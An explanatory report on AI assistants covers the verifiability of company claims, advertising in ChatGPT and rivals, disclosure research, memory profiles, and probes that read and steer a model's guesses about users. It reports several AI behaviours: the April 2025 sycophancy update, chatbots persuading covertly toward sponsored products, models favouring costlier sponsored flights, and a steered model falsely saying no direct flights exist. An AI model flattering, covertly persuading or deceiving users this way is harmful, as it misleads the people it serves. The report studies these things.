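How far anyone can verify a statement about an assistant depends on what the statement is about. The claims in this table are invented examples.

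| Subject of the claim | Example | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Our published prompt does not tell the model to promote paid plans." | Anyone can read the text. Confirming that the live product uses it takes technical proof from the company. |
| Behaviour | "The assistant does not urge people to buy an upgrade they don't need." | Outside testers can, with many repeated prompts. |
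| Training signals | "Thumbs-up clicks carry little weight in training." | Only someone with access to training records can. |
| Product measures | "We do not choose between versions by how often users return." | Only someone with access to release records and staff can. |
| Intention | "We optimize for your benefit and not for revenue." | Nobody can check it directly, though internal records could contradict it. |

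A company could prove which system prompt its assistant is using. Chan describes hardware-signed attestation, in which the computers running the assistant produce a cryptographic signature that identifies the prompt. An outsider could then compare the live prompt with the published one. Attestation might slow the service. Chan presents it as something developers could commit to for the future.

Only insiders can check the claims that mattered most in April 2025. An outsider could have measured the flattery within hours of the release, but could not have discovered the new reward signal or the weight OpenAI gave to the user trial. The public knows about these because OpenAI and some of its employees chose to disclose them.

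### Whether an uncheckable statement is worth having

Chan argues that a behaviour document without evidence of compliance can mislead. People may trust a model that departs from its published rules, or avoid one that follows them. A company could also respond to public criticism by rewriting the document without changing the model. Mixing claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't adds to the problem. Someone who confirms that ChatGPT doesn't push upgrades may also trust a nearby promise about engagement that nobody outside OpenAI can test.

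Defenders of disclosure can reply that a company has a lot to lose by breaking a public promise. Consumer law in many countries forbids companies to mislead customers about their products, so a false statement about an assistant's purpose can be used as evidence against the company. Courts and regulators can also demand internal records that users can't see. Employees can see when a decision contradicts the promise, and may object or tell a journalist. Breaking the promise can also damage the company's reputation. Because the Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI could hardly defend the April update as a matter of taste, and it conceded the conflict in its own account.

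This reply is convincing for specific promises and much less so for general ones. If a company said that it never uses thumbs-up clicks as a reward signal, users couldn't verify it, but one internal document could prove it false, so the company's lawyers would want to be sure it was true before publishing it. "Our goals are aligned with yours" would be much harder to disprove in court, and the prospect of liability may even encourage companies to prefer such statements. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could have a similar effect, leading developers to make their rules vaguer or leave out the ones they expect to find hard to meet.

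## What should users be told when the company earns money from the answer?

OpenAI has promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, users mainly need to know which part of the screen is the ad. If it is false, or true only in a narrow sense, they also need to know how money affects the advice. Psychologists have studied that problem in human advisers for two decades, and researchers have more recently run similar experiments with chatbots.

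### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. It added eight more countries over the next six months and 31 European countries on August 24. By October 21, the ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Plus, Pro and business plans carry no ads. *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that some American users objected to ads on Go because they thought a paid plan should have none.

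The ad appears in a box below the answer, labeled as sponsored. According to the help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI selects the ad based on the topic and apparent intent of the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about which conversations would suit it. If personalization is on, the system may also use past chats, saved memories and the ads that the user has clicked or hidden. When several ads qualify, OpenAI ranks them by factors that include relevance and the advertisers' bids. The company's original announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), mentioned only relevance.

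Advertisers can also ask for "conversion optimization", which steers ads toward people likely to do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). To measure whether people do so, advertisers can put the OpenAI Pixel, a piece of tracking code, on their websites. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that in a test of US telehealth sites, the pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

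On its help page for users, OpenAI describes the data behind ads as "information that stays within ChatGPT". But Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that, under its EU privacy policy, OpenAI also receives information from advertisers and data partners, including about purchases, and uses it partly to make ads more relevant. Both statements can be true if "stays" means only that data doesn't leave ChatGPT once it's there. Still, few readers of the help page would guess that their purchases elsewhere could affect the ads they see in ChatGPT.

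If the mattress buyer has personalization on, the saved budget could help select the ad. It is less clear whether the bad back could. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so a chat about back pain should have none. But that rule concerns where ads appear, and the help page doesn't cover whether a health detail from last spring can influence which ad appears when the user asks only about mattresses.

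ChatGPT's settings let users turn off ad personalization, exclude only past chats and memory from it, or delete the data that OpenAI keeps for ads. A menu on each ad lets them hide it, report it or find out why they are seeing it. According to Zoltan, personalization is on by default wherever OpenAI offers it. Turning it off changes how OpenAI selects ads but doesn't remove them. Users on the Free plan can remove ads without paying if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. Go subscribers would have to switch to the Free plan to get this option.

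OpenAI started more cautiously in Europe. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the company emailed European users on August 15 to say that ads would not be personalized at first, and that it would ask each user to opt in before that changed. The privacy policy that followed already covers personalized ads, with the user's consent as the legal basis, and gives past chats as an example of the data these ads would use. On December 6, Zoltan found that personalized ads were still unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Ads there depend on the current conversation and on basic context such as location and language.

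### What the promise about answers covers

OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. By default, the model has no access to the ad shown below its answer. This protects users, because that ad can't lead the model to praise the advertiser's product.

ChatGPT's answers do influence the ads. When personalization is on, the ad system can use the model's replies as well as the user's messages. If ChatGPT recommends a firm latex mattress, an ad for one may well appear underneath, and the user could mistake it for part of the advice.

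The promise also does little to address the slower effects of advertising revenue. OpenAI could favour a version of the model that draws people into more conversations about shopping, without any advertiser having altered an answer. The company's advertising principles commit it to not optimizing for time spent and to putting users' trust ahead of revenue. But these are stated principles, not audited facts, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* points out about the privacy claims. Outside testers could compare answers on free and paid accounts, which would expose crude favouritism toward advertisers but not the slower effects. A public archive of the ads, which EU law may eventually require, would make the comparison easier.

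In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, which it did not describe, and that few people dismissed the ads. Trust would likely stay stable if the ads were harmless, but also if they caused harm that users didn't notice.

### Other companies and other ways to earn

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed companies' official documents and found that the companies are converging on ads that are clearly labelled and separate from the answer. But the main assistants differ a good deal in where they show ads and what they do with conversations. The table is based on Zoltan's December 2026 comparison.

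| Assistant | Where users see ads | Whether conversations inform ads |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on Free and Go | Yes; past chats and memory too if personalization is on |
| Microsoft Copilot | In the chat, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Yes; chat history and memories too if personalization is on |
| Google's AI answers in Search | With the answers; inside them only in English, in 12 countries | The search does, and the user's Google ad profile if personalization is on |
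| Gemini app | No ads yet, though Google is hiring someone to add them | Not by default |
| Meta AI | None in the chat | Yes, for ads on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, UK and South Korea |
| Claude | None | No |

Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Its post *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the possible causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. The pledge removes that conflict of interest, but Anthropic still has the ordinary one of wanting its users to subscribe.

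Meta has taken nearly the opposite approach. It personalizes ads using what people type or say to its AI, except on topics it lists as sensitive, and users cannot turn this off. The chat has no ad label because it contains no ad. A person who asks Meta AI about mattresses on Monday may see a mattress ad on Instagram on Thursday without being told that the two are connected. A label on the ad would show that someone had paid for it, but not that the conversation was commercially useful to Meta. Users should be told that before they start typing.

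A commission on purchases ties the company's income to the recommendation more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would rank them by factors such as price, availability and whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI justified the last factor as a convenience to users, and it may be one, but it could also favor merchants that paid the fee, even with no ad on the screen. Separating paid from unpaid content doesn't help here, because the recommendation itself earns the money. OpenAI would have to tell buyers, next to the recommendation, that it takes a share of the sale.

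### When human advisers admit a conflict

Telling users that the company earns money from an answer could help them allow for any bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars and paid them according to their accuracy. These estimators saw the jars only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators suggested values.

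Some advisers were paid more when the estimator was accurate, and they suggested about $16 on average. Others were paid more when the estimator guessed high. These advisers suggested about $20 if the estimator didn't know about the incentive and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough. Their estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was secret and $14 when there was none. Estimators earned less and advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed than when it was secret.

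Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel entitled to push harder because the listener has had fair warning.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. In their experiments, the adviser stood to gain if people chose the worse of two options. Rejecting the advice after the disclosure seemed to imply that the adviser was dishonest, and some people also felt they should help the adviser earn the money. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

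Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to refuse it, and their advice improved. Sah later found that disclosure could also reduce bias where it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure helped when listeners could punish advisers who misled them. In all these cases disclosure changed the adviser's behaviour, whereas in the coin experiment the listener had to correct for the bias.

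### Which effects could carry over to software

The listener's difficulty should carry over most easily to AI assistants. Someone who learns that an adviser has an incentive to overstate a value still doesn't know how much to discount the adviser's estimate. A mattress buyer who learns that the assistant's company earns commissions likewise can't tell whether to ignore the recommendation or just check one other shop.

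An adviser must have feelings about fairness to feel entitled, and there is little reason to think a language model has them. But the people who run the product could feel entitled. A manager who has clearly labeled every ad may feel freer to approve more persuasive ones.

An ad system could come to exaggerate without anyone intending it. Suppose a label reduces purchases by a tenth. If the company then adjusts its ad system to maximize purchases, the system will drift toward whatever wording and timing restore the lost purchases. This could happen in ChatGPT, where advertisers can already optimize for purchases. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that OpenAI is introducing a feature that adapts an ad's wording to the conversation. It is not known whether the feature has led to exaggeration.

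Social pressure is probably weaker with an AI assistant than with a person. Most people can close a chat window without worrying about insulting anyone. They also usually shop in private, and privacy reduced the pressure in Sah's experiments. The pressure could be stronger for people who treat an assistant as a friend. In January 2026, US Senator Ed Markey warned the heads of seven technology companies that ads in chatbots could exploit users' emotional attachment.

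The hopeful result, in which advisers avoid conflicts of interest they would have to disclose, applies more to companies than to models, which can't refuse their makers' business arrangements. A company is more likely to refuse an arrangement if disclosing it would be embarrassing.

### What people notice inside a chatbot's answer

People tell researchers that they dislike the idea of ads in answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people in which 65% called such ads unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. Many worried that they would fail to notice hidden ads, and experiments suggest that this worry is justified.

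Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers, using a profile of the user's interests and personality that it compiled from the chat. They assigned 179 people to a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, while those who saw the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that looked only at satisfaction scores would decide to leave the label off.

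Very few participants clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. That would not work by default in ChatGPT, because the model doesn't have access to the ad until the user opens the ad's menu and chooses to share it with ChatGPT.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choices as well as opinions. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked an e-book from a real catalogue to receive afterwards. Without telling them, the researchers had chosen a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the results. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

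| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

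Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, which is the main reason the scores were low. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the labels and warning could have lowered the share by as much as about 12 points, or not at all. Even a 12-point drop would leave about half of people choosing a sponsored book.

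At the end, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Persuasion made no clear difference to how many kept it, so the chatbot had not simply talked people into books they didn't want. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in every group that had faced a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen labels throughout. Some people in that group evidently hadn't connected the label with the chatbot's enthusiasm. Salvi and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why so few participants could identify the promoted books.

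The books were inexpensive, and a choice that costs nothing may not deserve much scrutiny. People might be more careful with a $2,000 mattress, but they would also depend more on the advice, because they would know less about mattresses than frequent readers know about books.

### Does a gap between ad and answer suffice?

OpenAI argues that putting ads in a labelled box, visually separate from the answer, keeps the advice independent. Salvi and colleagues' study partly supports this, since the chatbot's arguments were what swayed people. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose them only slightly more often than chance, and not significantly more often than on the search page. An ad in its own box, beside an answer it really doesn't influence, probably has a similarly modest effect, but none of these experiments tested exactly that arrangement.

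*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and inserted the same short ad before, early in, late in or after each answer. It collected 18,576 judgments comparing pairs of these versions, with and without a label on the ad. Labelling the ads shifted people's preference toward the end of the answer, roughly where ChatGPT puts them. But people also tended to prefer positions where ads were less visible. A company that follows these preferences will place ads where they interrupt least, so more users may overlook them.

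Separating an ad from the answer identifies the ad but doesn't show that the answer is free of commercial influence. A person who sees one box marked "Sponsored" may reasonably assume that nobody paid for anything outside it. OpenAI says that assumption is correct for ChatGPT. It could be badly wrong in a retailer's app running on the same model, because the retailer's instructions shape the answer itself.

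Models tend to follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of the alternative when the company running the chatbot mildly encouraged it. The paper also tested short requests that users could make. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, asking for a comparison table is an effective defence. The mattress buyer could do this in a few seconds, but most people would need some reason to think of it.

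A useful notice would therefore describe the answer as well as the ad. In the retailer's app, it could state that the shop has instructed the assistant to favour the shop's own products. Where the company takes a commission, the notice could give the amount. For ChatGPT, it could state that the model had no information about which ad would appear. These statements are specific enough to be proved false, and they give the buyer information that the word "Sponsored" does not.

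The gap matters even less in Sponsored Agents, a format OpenAI is now testing. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduces the format, which lets a person who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. 최 reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers. Unlike the e-book readers, someone who clicks has at least chosen to hear from the seller. But they are then talking to a clearly labeled chatbot with a product to sell, and in the e-book experiment 55.5% of people in that position chose what it was selling.

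## What do assistants store about their users, and how much of it can users see?

The mattress buyer's bad back can influence today's answer, or the ad under it, only if ChatGPT can still retrieve that detail. Since 2024, OpenAI has twice changed how ChatGPT stores such details. At first, ChatGPT kept a list of short notes that users could read in full. It now compiles a broader profile in the background and shows users a summary.

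### How ChatGPT builds the profile

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish for her birthday card. ChatGPT saved such details during the conversation, either at the user's request or on its own, as notes that OpenAI calls saved memories. From September 2024, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved something, and users could open the full list of saved memories from that notice.

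The list missed a lot and went out of date, so in April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well. In May 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of old conversations and added it to every new chat, rather than searching them for relevant passages. ChatGPT would therefore have received a summary of unrelated conversations along with a question about mattresses.

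OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes the present system. "Dreaming" is the company's name for a background process that combines many conversations into one profile, without users having to ask it to remember anything. It also updates what it has written, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI began releasing this version on June 4, starting with paying users in the United States. Users can return to the older list if their account offers the option.

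OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful facts into later conversations, follows preferences and stays current. These goals are sensible, and the first saves users from repeating themselves, but none of them covers whether users would have wanted a detail kept or can find it afterwards. If OpenAI improves memory mainly against these measures, the system will tend to keep any detail that might be useful later.

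ChatGPT can also use files and connected apps. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for personal context only when that seems likely to improve the answer, and it may include personal details in a web search. The mattress buyer's budget could therefore narrow the search results before ChatGPT starts writing its answer.

Users can connect health records too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that since September 14, 2026, ChatGPT can use newly connected health data whenever it is relevant, without asking each time, unless the user has changed the general permission setting. Sensitive actions, such as emailing the data to somebody, still need approval. OpenAI justified the new default by noting that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking. New users who want to be asked each time will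 have to find the setting.

OpenAI has also changed what it tells users about sensitive details. In 2024, it announced a policy against saving health details unprompted, but the current help page doesn't repeat it. OpenAI now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and advises them to check their settings or use a temporary chat. This leaves users with more of the responsibility for keeping health details out of their profiles.

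### What the summary and Sources leave out

Users have two main views of this information. One is the memory summary, a page of prose about topics such as the user's work, hobbies and plans. Users can highlight a passage to correct it or type a change into a box, and ChatGPT updates the page.

OpenAI acknowledges that the summary is incomplete and may leave out details that are less relevant, that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". The help page doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. A designer might hesitate to include a health problem, for example, though that is the sort of detail a user would most want to check. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail about a particular area. This may reveal more, but the user then has to rely on the model's account of its own memory.

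The other view is Sources, a list that can appear under a personalized answer. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Users can tap it to see which saved memories, past chats and custom instructions helped personalize the reply, and Plus and Pro subscribers may also see files and emails. Users can then correct or delete an item, or mark it as not relevant.

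Sources is an improvement because it puts the information next to the answer it affected. If the mattress buyer sees last spring's chat in the list, they know the recommendation was personal. An empty list is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes the list as the model's own report of its context, not a full audit record. It warns that if a business keeps its own logs of what an AI system retrieved, those logs could disagree with the list. Ordinary users have no such logs to check the list against.

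Sources also disappears when a user shares a conversation. This protects the sender's privacy, but a friend who opens the link will see a recommendation for a $400 mattress with no sign that the sender's budget influenced it.

### Removing a detail

ChatGPT can hold the same fact in several places, so most controls remove only part of it. The table follows OpenAI's help page.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
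|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the detail less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a chat | The conversation goes | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
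| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The memories shown in the summary go, and memory stops | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns memory back on |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses future access to it | Past chats that already used its content |

"Don't mention this again" is the easiest of these to misread, because many people would take it as an instruction to forget. OpenAI promises only that there will be fewer future references to the information. The assistant can still take a user's bad back into account when recommending a mattress, without mentioning it.

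A user would struggle to guess from a button marked "delete" how to remove every mention of the bad back. They would have to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat that mentions it, including archived ones, and check the file library and any connected apps. The change may then take a while to spread through the system.

Even when memory is off, OpenAI may use limited context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, which it treats as separate from personalization. There is a good case for this, since someone in danger may have turned memory off months earlier for unrelated reasons. But "off" then means only that ChatGPT has stopped personalizing, and most people would take it to mean more than that.

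It is simpler to keep a detail out of memory in the first place. A temporary chat creates no memories unless the user saves it, which turns it into an ordinary chat. Since August 2026, users have been able to let temporary chats use existing memories, but this is off by default. Users can also give a project its own memory, so that planning a divorce there doesn't affect answers elsewhere. Locked chats, introduced in October 2026, may give a false sense of security. Locking a chat hides it from the regular history and stops new messages in it from personalizing other chats, but ChatGPT keeps anything it remembered before the chat was locked.

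### Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI

Google can draw on much richer data. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a feature that connects the Gemini app to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. It is optional, and users choose which apps to link. Google explains on its help page that linking Photos includes "insights derived from these", and that linking Search services includes saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. Gemini could therefore find a mention of the bad back in an old search, even if the user had never brought it up in a chat.

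Google is gradually introducing a switch that turns Personal Intelligence off for a single conversation. With Personal Intelligence off, Gemini ignores past chats, connected apps and the user's standing instructions, but can still use what the user said earlier in the same conversation. Users can also view or delete their past chats. Android Authority reported in mid-2026 that Gemini Live, the spoken version, had begun using memories of past chats and some connected apps, and that Google had turned this on automatically for people already using Personal Intelligence. Google extended their earlier consent, which had covered typed conversations, to speech.

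The other three assistants also have memory. Anthropic introduced it for Claude in 2025, first for workplace teams, with a separate memory for each project and a summary that users could read and edit. Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI gained memory the same year, and both let users delete what the assistant had saved. Meta AI could also draw on a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts, which, like Google's search records, may go back well before the person's first conversation with the assistant. How much older data a company can connect to its assistant probably matters more to users than small differences between the memory screens.

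### What 80 people's accounts contained

Company help pages describe what memory can store. To find out what it actually stores, Dash and colleagues relied on EU law, which gives people the right to a copy of their data. They recruited ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site where people are paid to take part in research. Each participant had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT actively for at least 90 days. The participants requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to the study.

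The files recorded each use of "bio", the internal tool ChatGPT used to write memories. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation message and matched each one to the saved text and the user message just before it. The 2,050 memories came from 65 of the 80 participants. The relevant conversations contained 22,971 user messages, so roughly one message in eleven led to a memory.

To determine whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each memory, researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 memories followed such a request. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% on its own.

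A keyword search will miss some requests, such as "Keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", which contains none of the phrases the paper lists. Those phrases are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. But even if the search caught only one request in five, ChatGPT would still have saved about 80% of the memories without being asked. In a larger analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan, and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6%.

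Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the memories. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, as EU law defines it, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The workshop version of the paper gives the counts as 575 and 151 memories. Of the 65 users, 59 had at least one memory with personal data and 35 had at least one with data in a protected category.

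These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, their labels matched each other 88% of the time and matched the model's only 74% of the time. The EU definition of personal data covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably includes "User prefers concise answers" once it is attached to a named account. The 28% is therefore better read as the share of memories containing something recognizably identifying, such as a name, an employer or an address.

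The model also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. One recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that the user was afraid of failure, particularly in career decisions. But the largest category by far was "desires", which appeared in 73% of the psychological memories and covered any preference, wish or goal, so wanting bullet points could count. Emotions appeared in 153 memories, about 7% of the full set. The researchers' labels for psychological information matched the model's 93% of the time, so the main difficulty is the breadth of the category.

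Garimella found that about 65% of the memories in that larger collection held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. The more sensitive memories included lists of medication with doses, a missed mortgage payment and a database password from a student's homework. About 6% identified other people, including children, spouses, colleagues and former partners, who had no way of knowing that a profile mentioned them. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors. The results for rare categories deserve the most caution because some contain only a handful of memories.

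Memories that are harmless individually can also identify a user when combined. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at a named company and whose wife, Maria, is expecting a second child. Each fact describes many people, but together they could be enough to identify the user with a couple of searches.

### How closely memories follow what people said

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what the user said. At face value, this gives a simple picture of an average account:

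2,050 memories ÷ 65 users ≈ 32 memories each
16% of 32 ≈ 5 memories not directly grounded

Five doubtful entries out of 32 would be tolerable in a shopping assistant but worrying in one that gave medical advice. But "not directly grounded" doesn't mean false, and the 84% is less reliable than it seems. It measures the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's record, so it may be an average over words rather than the percentage of memories that are grounded. The record also included earlier memories written by ChatGPT, so a word like "prefers" could match because ChatGPT had used it before. The overlap was 47% when each memory was compared with only the message that prompted it.

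That lower figure doesn't measure error either, because an accurate paraphrase uses different words. In a separate, more informative check, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's record, and its ratings closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 50.

| Rating | Share of memories | In an average account of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | About 24 |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 4 or 5 |
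| Weakly supported | 5% | 1 or 2 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | About 1 |

Even the bottom row needs careful interpretation, because one memory in it gave a user's name that ChatGPT had probably read in an uploaded file the rating model couldn't see. The weakly supported memories include a more typical mistake. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," which is a fair guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend.

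A well-grounded memory can also mislead if it is out of date. The mattress buyer mentioned a tight budget last spring, and a rating model would classify that memory as directly stated even if the buyer has since had a pay rise.

The number of memories varied considerably between participants, and 15 had none. The count of 32 covers everything ChatGPT wrote, including updates to earlier entries, so the list a user sees could be shorter. Most of the participants were men, and about two-thirds were under 35. More importantly, the study examined the older system of separate notes. Its results don't show how accurate the profile is that ChatGPT now compiles in the background, where a wrong guess may be hard to notice in a paragraph of correct ones.

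### Rewording a question before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that warns users what ChatGPT might store from a message and suggests a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The tool runs on smaller open models trained to imitate ChatGPT's memories. When these models wrote a memory for every message, instead of only for those ChatGPT had drawn memories from, the share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

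The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the new versions revealed less about the user, and the researchers found that about nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. The mattress buyer could do the same by hand and ask which mattresses under $500 suit people with back pain.

This may not keep much out of the profile. The test compared how private the wordings were, but didn't check what ChatGPT then saved. The person who asked about Nirvana had said nothing personal, and ChatGPT wrote a memory anyway. If someone repeatedly asks impersonal questions about back pain, ChatGPT may well save a memory about that too.

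### What a request for one's data adds

The data that participants received includes things that ChatGPT's memory screens don't show, such as the conversations with their timestamps, the model that wrote each reply, the chats the user has shared and the replies the user has rated. The most useful part is the log of the "bio" tool, which gives the exact wording of each memory, when ChatGPT wrote it and which message prompted it.

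Sources links an answer to a memory, and the log links that memory to the remark it came from. For example, the saved memory might be "User has chronic back pain," when the log shows that the user had only complained of stiffness after a long drive. From the settings page, the user could see that the entry was wrong but not where it came from. The log is part of the conversation record, so it may still contain a memory that the user has deleted from the list.

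The 80 participants included 27 people in the United States, so the files evidently aren't limited to Europeans. But they are not easy to read: Dash and colleagues used software to pick out the entries, and few people will search thousands of messages for an internal confirmation phrase. The donated data also comes from the older system, in which one message produced one memory. A profile that ChatGPT compiles from many conversations may not trace back to any single message, and users could not learn from a copy of the profile alone which of their remarks went into it.

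## Could users be shown what the model infers but does not write down?

Even a complete copy of a user's data leaves out the inferred profile. If the mattress buyer turns memory off and asks for something decent that won't cost a fortune, the model may still treat the buyer as short of money. That guess exists only as numbers the model computes while reading the message, so the buyer has no entry to open, correct or delete.

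Researchers can read some of these guesses, and in 2024 a group from Harvard and Google built TalkTuner, a chatbot that displayed them to the person typing. It was the first full demonstration of the idea. TalkTuner ran on Llama 2, an open model from Meta that has long been superseded, so its exact figures are a poor guide to today's assistants. The method needs only access to a model's internal numbers, but for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only the companies that run them could build such a display.

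### Reading and changing the guess

At each stage of processing a text, a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers, its internal state. TalkTuner's researchers wanted to know whether these numbers reflected the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models play users of known types, recorded the chatbot's internal state during each conversation, and trained linear probes for each attribute. A linear probe is a small separate program that multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. For a choice between two groups, it works like this:

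score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The h's are the numbers in the internal state, and the w's and b are the weights and constant the probe learned from the practice conversations. If the state were just two numbers, 3 and 1, and a "wealthy user" probe had weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, the score would be (0.5 × 3) + (−1 × 1) + 0.5 = 1, which gives an estimated 73% probability that the user is wealthy.

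The same weights can also change the guess. Researchers add a multiple of them to the internal state while the model is writing, a technique called steering:

new state = h + α × w

Setting α to 2 changes the invented state to 4 and −1, which raises the score to 3.5 and the probability to 97%. The model now answers the same message as if someone richer had sent it.

For steering, TalkTuner used a separate set of "control probes", which produced the intended change in 93% to 100% of test questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, when the researchers marked a user as poor, the chatbot falsely claimed that no direct flights to Hawaii existed. Someone who saw only that answer would have had no reason to connect it to an assumption about the user's money.

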